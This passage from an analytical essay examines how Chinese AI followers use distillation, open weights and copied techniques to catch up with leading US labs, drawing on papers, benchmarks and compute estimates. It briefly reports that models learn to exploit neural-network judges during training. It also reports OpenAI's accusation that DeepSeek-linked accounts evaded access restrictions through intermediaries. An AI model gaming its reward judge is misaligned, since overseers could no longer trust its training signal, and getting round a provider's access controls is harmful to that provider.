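
These times don't include the research. The Olmo team had worked out its recipe on smaller models and then applied it quickly to the large one. A follower can also prepare its prompts, tasks and software before the leader releases a new model, then send it the prompts once it is out. Anthropic says that MiniMax, which switched to a new Claude model in less than a day, was still training the model it meant to release. Collecting outputs and training can therefore overlap.

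The later stages probably take much longer for the largest models. Lambert calls fine-tuning on a teacher's answers the start of "a long, strenuous process" of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Kimi K3, which was released 37 days later. Olmo 3's post-training took nine days, about a quarter of that time. If Lambert is right, the response time for a model like Kimi K3 is well over a month, even for a company with a base model ready.

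### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The follower also has to choose a teacher, and the strongest model is often a poor choice. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B taught their student better than DeepSeek-R1 did, although R1 scored 23 points higher than QwQ-32B on one science test. Some teachers made the student worse. Its average on three programming tests fell from about 17 percent before any of this training to 0.5 percent after training on programming answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

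Raoof and colleagues got a similar result with agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of their five teachers on the tests but produced the worst student, which averaged 11.9 percent. The student of Z.ai's older, open-weight GLM-4.7 scored 18.2 percent. The closed model's hidden reasoning may explain part of this, but it can't explain all such cases. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student learned from its teachers' probabilities, and the most capable teacher was still the least effective.

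*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) attributes the trouble to differences in reasoning style. Small differences at each step add up over a long solution until the student reaches a point its training never covered. Tool use has the same problem. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that students learn more easily from a teacher that makes many small tool calls than from one that plans at length and then makes a large call.

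Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared 11 teachers and five students in all 55 pairings. They think the best examples are ones the student probably would not have written but that are still within its reach. To measure this, they use each token's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives it, and its *rank* among all the tokens the student might have written. They divide the average rank by the average surprisal and treat a low ratio as a sign of a good example.

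In a hypothetical example, a student gives a token a 95 percent chance and ranks it first. The ratio is 1 / 0.05, or about 20, and the student has little to learn from the token. A token with a 5 percent chance that ranks second has a ratio of 2 / 3.0, or about 0.7. It is surprising, but the student still ranks it near the top. A token with a 0.1 percent chance that ranks fortieth has a ratio of 40 / 6.9, or about 6, and is probably too strange to help. Across the five students, the ratio's rank correlation with performance after training averaged 0.86.

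Computing the ratio takes only a small sample of each teacher's answers, so a follower could use it to rule out bad teachers fairly quickly. The follower would still need some trial and error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes the choice of teacher as an open problem, and proposes showing the student the first part of a solution and checking how often the student can finish it.

All these students are far smaller than the models that leading Chinese developers train, and a stronger student may get more from a strong teacher. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was 4.6 points behind the best teacher for the smallest student but came within 0.3 points for the largest. However, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was more than 10 points behind the best teacher even with the largest student.

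If an older or open-weight model often teaches as well as the leader's newest one, a follower has less reason to wait for the leader's next release. Lambert suspects that distillation may not require the most advanced models. A follower that uses an open-weight model might still depend on the leader indirectly, because that model may have been trained on outputs from one of the leader's earlier models.

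## How much capability does this training transfer?

The clearest measurements of how much ability a student model picks up from its teacher come from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in 2025. Because DeepSeek controlled both the teacher and the students, we know which teacher the students had and how many examples they saw.

### What small models learned from DeepSeek-R1

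In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated. These student models had no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1 and four Qwen students solved on a single try. AIME 2024 is a hard mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench contains problems from programming contests.

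| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest of these students scored within ten points of R1 on every test. Scores fell faster as the students got smaller. Going from 32 to 14 billion parameters lowered the AIME score by 3 points, and going from 14 to 7 billion lowered it by 14. The last step, which cut the size by a factor of nearly five, lowered it by another 27.

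How much a student seems to lose also depends on the test. On MATH-500, the smallest student solved 84 percent of the problems. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 percent, R1 scored 46.5 points above that level and the smallest student only 8.8. The same student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without this kind of reasoning, 28.9 to 9.3 on AIME, but lost to it 33.8 to 49.9 on GPQA. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would greatly overestimate what the student had learned.

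### Why imitation looked hopeless in 2023

Two years earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of training in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style, and the raters often missed the errors.

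Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual test. A student model trained on them improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The researchers concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous amount of imitation data or a better base model.

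Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 needed around 4 billion tokens of data, nearly 27 times the largest set from 2023. The Qwen base models that DeepSeek used as students were also much stronger than those available in 2023, and R1's outputs included its reasoning. None of the published experiments separates the effects of these three changes, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

Later work therefore overturned the finding that imitation teaches only style, but not the finding that students improve mainly on what the data covers. OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from its larger ones, still do worse on questions that need a lot of factual recall, according to Epoch AI. A follower's training set of a million examples can cover mathematical reasoning fairly well, but not everything a much larger model has read.

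### Coding agents in 2026

Developers now compete mostly on agents, and long coding tasks differ a good deal from competition problems. For *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) collected 207,489 sessions in which two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, worked on real software projects. They then fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen models on the sessions.

Their best student, which started from a model already specialised in coding, rose from 51.6 to 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests. The teachers scored 72.0 and 80.2, so training closed half the gap to the weaker teacher and about a third of the gap to the stronger one. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the student rose from 28.4 to 36.8 percent, which closed about a third of the gap to either teacher. These students recovered much less of their teachers' advantage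 than one might expect from the R1 scores, though they were also much smaller than their teachers.

Students with less training in coding gained far more. A general-purpose model of the same size rose from 22.0 to 56.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The coding specialist, which started about 30 points higher, reached 57.0 with the same training data and agent software. With different agent software, the final gap was seven points. If a follower's model has had little training in a skill, a teacher's examples can apparently close most of its gap with other models of its size.

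Training on more examples may harm a student that is already good at the task. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a newer 9-billion-parameter model that already solved 57.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning it on a stronger model's sessions lowered its scores on three coding tests by 1.4 to 3.1 points. When it instead trained on its own attempts, with the stronger model supplying probabilities for each token, its scores rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points.

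He and colleagues deliberately kept the teacher's failed sessions, and expect removing them would have recovered some of the loss. They also used far fewer tasks than Ahmad and colleagues did. Even so, the comparison suggests that a follower near the frontier has less to gain from a rival's text than one starting from scratch. The method that did help needs the teacher's probabilities, so it would require an open-weight teacher.

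### A several-fold saving in compute

Test scores alone don't show how much distillation is worth to a developer that could also have trained a larger model. Epoch AI tried to express its value as a saving in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. In April 2026 it tentatively concluded that distillation could probably reduce the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

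To match the R1 students' scores without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more pretraining compute for GPQA and at least a hundred times more for MATH. Epoch AI considers the large difference between these figures suspicious and does not think either applies to general ability.

Its second example is Olmo 3, which needed one-sixth as many training tokens as the best open models of its size, and therefore about one-sixth of the pretraining compute. The developers also improved their data and methods in other ways, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI says that Olmo 3 outperformed those rivals on several benchmarks, but the paper *Olmo 3* claims only that its reasoning model narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 32B. If the model was still behind, some of the apparent efficiency gain reflects its lower performance.

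The third example is OpenAI's mini models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models fall further behind on some benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens it trained them on, so we can't convert a saving in parameters into a saving in training compute.

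A month later, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reported a more direct measurement. Its models, which have 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and needed two to ten times less compute than other small models with competitive scores. This fits Epoch AI's range well. However, the models learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text, and they were smaller than the teacher.

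That second difference affects nearly all the evidence. These experiments measure how cheaply a developer can shrink a model, but a leading follower is usually trying to build one about as large as the leader's. Claude Opus 4.8 may have about 1.5 trillion parameters, a figure scaling01 infers from a remark by Cursor's chief executive. If so, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is larger than one of the models it may have learned from. Moonshot had also already paid for the pretraining that a small student avoids. Distillation could still have saved compute in the later stages, but we can't work out how much from a figure for small models.

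Leading developers also distil, since they can train a public model on the outputs of a larger one that they keep private. scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably made Claude Fable 5 from Mythos Preview this way. Epoch AI points out that a method that makes both sides five times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. A follower gains on the leader only to the extent that the leader's model is a better teacher than any the follower could build or download. This advantage is presumably smaller now that there are good open-weight teachers.

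### Does reinforcement learning do most of the work?

Lambert thinks people overrate distillation because they imagine the student model learning from the rival's model throughout training. In his account, the rival's outputs mostly give the student a starting point, which mattered more when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance because developers have scaled it up, and he expects this trend to continue. Lambert builds open models using other models' outputs, so he has both direct experience of the work and a stake in the debate.

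The best evidence for his view is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from a base model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without first giving it any worked examples. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, close to the finished R1's 79.8. On GPQA Diamond it scored 75.8 percent, higher than R1's 71.5. R1-Zero's writing was awkward to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but it had learned to reason without copying a reasoning model.

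Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages in the training data for DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add any on purpose. As a check, they applied reinforcement learning to an older Qwen mathematics model, released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. It scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version. This is DeepSeek's own account, and the company has an interest in showing that it didn't need OpenAI's outputs. But the result makes it hard to argue that a model needs another model's reasoning to learn to reason.

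Whether a model can learn without examples seems to depend on its size. DeepSeek's early attempts with base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did learn, but after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning it solved only 47.0 percent of AIME problems. A model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6 percent. Distillation thus has a clear advantage for small models, but a much smaller one for the large models that leading followers train.

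The reply to Lambert's argument is that a good starting point saves a lot of reinforcement learning, even for a large model. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, and training makes the attempt more or less likely according to its advantage

A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If all 16 attempts fail, no attempt is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question with probability *p* has at least one success with probability

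1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If p is 0.1 percent, only 1.6 percent of such questions produce a success. If a teacher's examples first raise p to 10 percent, 81 percent do. The developer gets about 50 times as many useful questions from the same number of attempts.

DeepSeek's own scores show that a model can learn a lot from relatively few examples. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of worked examples, the model reached 59.0 percent on AIME before any reinforcement learning. A follower without its own reasoning model could have got such examples from a rival and skipped much of the early trial and error. It might also have paid experts to write them, or started with easier questions and trained the model on its rare successes. Those methods are slower or more expensive, but they don't depend on the rival's releases.

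The saving is probably largest where each attempt takes a long time to test. Guo and colleagues explain that they used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 was hardly better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. Lambert himself thinks distillation is likely very useful when a developer moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research physics on which American models are far ahead. A follower could use a leading model's solutions for its first round of fine-tuning and then continue training on its own.

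He also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" in Interconnects. A company that can't get enough chips can buy a rival's answers as it needs them, and the rival generates them in its own data centre. The Olmo 3 developers used millions of GPU hours on other people's machines to make synthetic data. Such outside compute helps followers that are short of chips more than it helps an American company with its own data centres.

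Comparisons between companies have not settled how much distillation helps. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models. This suggests that model quality does not simply follow from the number of exchanges. It is weak evidence that DeepSeek did without distillation, because the company may have used other teacher models or escaped detection. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study how much distillation contributes before Congress adopts strict rules against it. tilmanr and Schaeffer still think its influence on Chinese models is plausibly significant, and they single it out because it should be relatively easy to prevent.

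### When a student passes its teacher

All of DeepSeek's students stayed below R1, but this does not establish that a follower that distils can never pass the leader. The White House also said, in a memorandum of April 2026, that models developed through unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on select benchmarks.

But a student can go beyond its teacher's examples. A developer can use several teachers, each for the subject it is best at, or start from a better base model than the teacher had. It can also keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check, so that the student imitates the teacher's best work, although Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from discarding wrong answers. Most importantly, it can continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for success even on problems the teacher would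 have failed.

The R1 students had plenty of room to improve through reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5 percent of AIME problems on a single try, but 83.3 percent when it answered each one 64 times and its most common answer was scored. It could often find the right answer but didn't produce it reliably, a problem that reinforcement learning is good at correcting. Guo and colleagues say that adding this training could have improved their students substantially.

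Anthropic's own models may include an example of a student outperforming its teacher. At one time Claude Sonnet, the mid-sized model, performed better than Claude Opus, the large one, and Interconnects attributes much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. However, Anthropic had full access to both models and could choose the best unreleased version as a teacher, which a rival can't do.

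In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on vulnerabilities his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities were not public, and a model passed only if it found and exploited them. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai allegedly distilled it from. An older Qwen model had done badly on the same test despite strong scores on public benchmarks, so the test can evidently detect a model that is good only at benchmarks.

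Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Lebovic notes that they do not represent the models' full range of abilities. The distillation is also only alleged, so GLM 5.1 may have gained its hacking skills mostly without it. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that such models look comparable only on select benchmarks.

By the time Lebovic published his results, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, which did better than GLM 5.1, so the results don't show that Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic. A follower's model can outperform the model whose outputs it was trained on and still be worse than the leader's next model. To take the lead, the follower would have to improve on the earlier model by more than the leader did in the same period, or the leader would have to stop releasing new models.

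### From compute to months

There is no accepted way to estimate from the measurements above how many months distillation takes off a follower's lag, because a saving in training compute may affect a large part of a developer's work or only a small one.

Suppose that distillation makes a follower five times as efficient in everything it does, and that computing power doubles every six months. The fivefold gain then equals log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months of growth in computing power. This is much longer than most estimates of the whole lag, which might seem to suggest that followers would be far behind without distillation.

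Now suppose the saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went into the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. In the same proportions, a fivefold saving on the final run would reduce total compute spending from 100 to 92. That is worth log₂(100/92) ≈ 0.12 doublings, or about three weeks.

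Neither figure estimates the real effect, because the first applies the saving to experiments that distillation may not help with, and the second leaves out the synthetic data that a follower no longer has to generate. OpenAI's budget in 2024 may also be a poor guide to a Chinese company's in 2026. But the same fivefold saving can plausibly be worth anything from a few weeks to over a year, depending on assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check.

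A follower that saves half its compute can release the same model earlier or use the saved compute to train a better model for the original release date. In the second case, the lag shrinks because the follower's score is higher, and the number of months it shrinks by depends on how quickly the leader's scores have been rising.

scaling01 tried a different approach in the summer of 2026 and looked for the effect of distillation in the speed of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese developers have gained faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute. The author doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, the index may reward skills that respond well to reinforcement learning, and the comparison picked out the two fastest-rising Chinese companies.

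A proper experiment would train the same base model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Researchers would then measure how much longer the version trained without those outputs took to reach a given score. DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models comes closest, but it tested fine-tuning against reinforcement learning instead of combining them, and it measured final scores rather than the time taken to reach them. According to Interconnects, the effect of distillation on Chinese models is unlikely to be easy to measure in months.

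## How quickly are techniques copied, and must copying wait for a release?

A follower can learn a great deal without training on the leader's outputs. It can rebuild the leader's techniques, and it sometimes learns about them before the leader releases anything.

### What each route waits for

Epoch AI says techniques can spread through gossip, staff moves and reconstruction from public information. Public information comes out in stages, so it helps to consider each stage separately.

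| Route | What the follower can learn | What it must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something is possible | That the effort will pay off, and perhaps the general approach | An announcement |
| Product behaviour | What the finished model does and how long it takes | A release |
| Papers | As much of the method as the developer discloses | Publication |
| Open weights | The architecture, and a working model to build on | Publication |
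| Staff moves and gossip | Methods, plans and failed experiments | Nothing |
| Theft | Code, data or the model itself | Nothing |

Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others know it can be done and put more effort into it, so proof alone can be valuable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

When a follower learns of a leader's methods through staff moves, gossip or theft, its timing depends on when the leader develops a capability internally, not on when the leader releases it. Suppose a researcher brings a new method to the follower two months after the leader first has the capability, and the follower needs four months to rebuild it. The follower then has the capability at month 6, whether the leader releases its model at month 3 or month 9. If the follower releases its own model a month later,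 its measured lag is four months in the first case and −2 months in the second. The independent follower in the earlier example had the same lags, but this follower copied the leader's method. Release dates can therefore show that a follower doesn't need the leader's releases, but not that it could manage without the leader's research.

The evidence on how much followers learn from job moves and informal talk between researchers is mostly anecdotal. Researchers do move from leading companies to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. But Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. Epoch AI thinks that knowledge spreading between neighbouring firms probably favours the leaders, since many of them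 are close together in the San Francisco Bay Area. Gossip may therefore help the leaders keep up with one another more than it helps followers in China.

### The reasoning models that followed o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first of the current reasoning models. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing before answering. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. The full model solved 74 percent of AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Customers could use only a weaker preview, so rivals knew what the full model could do before anyone outside the company could try it.

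OpenAI also published a few samples of the model's reasoning, but showed users only summaries. It gave competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on the reasoning. The announcement didn't explain how OpenAI rewarded the model or what problems it trained the model on.

Outsiders began by studying the samples. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), published in October, describes how an academic team analysed their structure and then built training examples that included backtracking and reflection. By December, *o1-Coder* (2024) listed 15 related projects, six of them from industry. But researchers were still guessing at the method. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a proposed roadmap for reproducing o1, emphasised searching among possible solutions and giving the model frequent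 feedback as it worked.

DeepSeek (2024) had already released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, and said it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. *Reasoning Revealed* gives scores from DeepSeek that put the model ahead on AIME, with 52.5 percent to o1-preview's 44.6, but the model led on only three of six reasoning benchmarks.

The finished R1 followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with the 17 December version of o1, using OpenAI's published scores because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. R1 scored about the same as o1 on the AIME mathematics test (79.8 to 79.2), slightly lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5 to 75.7), and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 at mathematics about four months after OpenAI announced o1, but only about one month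 after the December version.

DeepSeek's recipe was simpler than the roadmap's. On reasoning problems, it rewarded the model only for a correct final answer and for following the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge answers, because models learn to exploit such judges during long training. Its learning algorithm also omitted the usual second network, which estimates how well an attempt is going and is typically about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek reproduced o1's capability, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether o1 was trained the same way.

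DeepSeek's response time is also uncertain. It had developed the learning algorithm in earlier work, so it didn't start from nothing when OpenAI announced o1 in September. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If this is true, Anthropic must have had most of the pieces already, and may have learned little more from the announcement than which ones to combine. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lags longer than these dates suggest.

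Followers could copy o1 quickly partly because its method is applied in post-training. A new pretraining technique takes longer to copy. In Epoch AI's example, a follower understands such a technique on the day of release but still needs three months for a new training run.

### AlphaFold 2 before its paper

An earlier case shows that copying can succeed without a release. In late 2020, DeepMind presented the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, at a contest called CASP14. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew only its general design. The system compared related protein sequences using attention, the central mechanism in language models, and predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from these comparisons. DeepMind had not yet published the detailed architecture, loss functions or training methods.

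A small academic team worked out its own versions of these and built RoseTTAFold in about seven months. The team's paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's. RoseTTAFold was good but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, it scored about 80.3 out of 100 for structural similarity on the contest's proteins, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. That left RoseTTAFold about twice as far from a perfect match. It trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI roughly estimates was half the computing power used to train AlphaFold 2.

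DeepMind withheld the details for seven months, which preserved its lead in accuracy, but others could still build a useful system. A holding period gives little protection against this kind of copying if the company announces its results at the start. If the company says nothing, a follower without inside information has to make the discovery for itself.

Ten weeks, four months and seven months are probably shorter than typical response times. Both cases are well known because the copying worked. Failed attempts get less attention, and followers can't deliberately copy a technique they have never heard of.

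### How far does know-how spread?

A broader picture comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and asked how much of the difference in their scores on a broad academic test, MMLU-Pro, came from computing power. Their regression is

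ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ cᵢ + δ + ν + εᵢ,

where yᵢ is the model's score after correcting for guessing and cᵢ is its training compute. The term δ captures when the model came out, ν captures who made it, and εᵢ is whatever remains. An effect of size *e* is worth as much as multiplying the compute by

M = 10^(e/β).

The estimate of β is 0.789, and δ is 0.692 for models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) relative to those from the first, which ended in September 2023. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score. Mertens and colleagues treat this as progress that the whole field shared.

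Differences between developers are larger, at up to 61-fold. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as a comparison group of small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Because the comparison is with small developers, the 61-fold figure does not measure a leader's advantage over a follower. Microsoft did not have the best models in this period, but some developers are very good at making small models efficient. The "secret sauce" in the paper's title also includes good data and teacher models, so part of the advantage may come from distillation.

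The estimates for the leaders are too imprecise to fill the gap. The coefficient for OpenAI implies that it was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, and thus four to five times as efficient as DeepSeek. But a rough 95 percent interval runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency. OpenAI also doesn't publish its training compute, so the study relies on an outsider's estimates.

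Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than is often assumed. Their results show that developers differ in ways that computing power and release dates can't explain, but not how long any one technique stays secret, because the regression estimates a single average advantage for each developer over the whole period. Suppose a leader becomes three times as efficient every year and everyone else copies each improvement six months later. The leader will always look √3 ≈ 1.7 times as efficient as the rest, even though it keeps each improvement secret for only six months. The gain shared by all developers is also ambiguous, since several may have made the same discovery independently.

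### Open weights as a shared base

DeepSeek published R1's weights and its recipe, so other developers could start from the model itself. Some people in the Chinese industry told AI Proem that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier, and the country's other laboratories keep pace by adding their own post-training. One person said that months of experiments could still turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next open release. AI Proem heard that Kimi K2.5 was built on DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 on V3.2, but could not verify either claim.

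A company that "built on" DeepSeek may have started from its weights, which avoids most of the pretraining, or borrowed only its architecture and done the pretraining itself. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by further training its own base model, which suggests that anything it took from DeepSeek V3 was mainly design. AI Proem itself warns against attaching so much importance to one supplier. If the account is right, big improvements in Chinese base models should cluster shortly after DeepSeek's releases, which somebody could check.

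American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a 975-billion-parameter model that the company had pretrained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Dong Jing of the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, citing the Financial Times, reports that its architecture draws on DeepSeek-V3. Raschka, who writes about model design, explains that after pretraining, the company first fine-tuned the model on data that Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models had produced. Reinforcement learning came next, with over 30 million attempts, and took up the larger part of the computing power spent after pretraining, so it is unclear how much of Inkling's ability comes from Kimi. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that other prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

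They have a legal reason for this. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* points out that Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs in the same way. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that wants American companies to sell access for this purpose, describes capability passing from American closed models to Chinese open ones, allegedly without permission, and then back to American developers.

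A follower may therefore depend on another follower, and the delays add up. Suppose a leader holds a model for three months, a first follower takes three months to match it and one month to publish the weights, and a second follower needs four months to learn from those weights. The second follower's true lag is 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 11 months. If both followers depend fully on the model before them and the leader holds its model for another six months, the lag grows to 17 months. The second follower would also be stuck if the first stopped publishing its weights, even if the leader changed nothing. Sequoia says that Western products built on Chinese models would keep working in that case but gradually fall behind. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

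### Does copying close a gap in computing power?

Leading developers copy too. They read academic papers, can study open models, and hire researchers from smaller companies. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a large shortage of computing power. As with distillation, a technique that helps both sides equally doesn't change the gap between them.

Copying can still narrow the overall gap if the leader's methods add more efficiency than the follower's. Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and private methods that make it four times as efficient, while a follower has 1 unit and methods that make it twice as efficient. Their effective compute is 40 and 2, a ratio of 20. If each adopts all the other's methods, and the gains multiply, both become eight times as efficient. Their effective compute is then 80 and 8, a ratio of 10. The leader has lost its advantage in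 methods but still has ten times the compute. The ratio would fall to 5 if the follower copied the leader and kept its own methods secret, but many Chinese followers publish theirs.

Equal access to a technique doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favours the leader. But a follower can avoid some of the leader's dead ends. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses, speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. If that is roughly right, a follower with far less compute matched the leader's first attempt at a new kind of model. However, much of R1's efficiency came from DeepSeek's own inventions, and OpenAI could then read DeepSeek's paper and adopt whatever was better.

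The argument also has to fit the lags that analysts measure. The same simplified calculation that turned a 3.5-fold disadvantage in compute into an 11-month lag would turn a tenfold disadvantage into a lag of about 20 months (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings). The average Chinese lag has been closer to seven months. Either the leading followers' disadvantage is much smaller than tenfold, or they benefit from something that helps them more than it helps the leaders. Epoch AI considers distillation a more likely explanation than copied techniques, but not a sufficient one.

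Followers' budgets support the view that copying techniques saves only part of the cost of research. MiniMax and Z.ai could in principle leave exploration to the leading developers, but they still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

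## What is the evidence that followers trained on leaders' models?

On 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said that the Chinese company may have "inappropriately" used its models' output. OpenAI had seen some evidence that groups in China were trying to distil American models and was still reviewing the matter, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not go into detail, according to Fortune (2025).

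Over the next year, others made the claim more confidently. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the same committee that independent reporting had corroborated this. But of the two articles he cites, one is about OpenAI's investigation and the other about Sacks's statement, so both seem to rely on the original accusers.

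OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of distillation as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the two sentences that come closest to describing evidence. OpenAI says it observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions and using intermediaries to hide the source of their requests. It also says it knows that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models automatically "for distillation".

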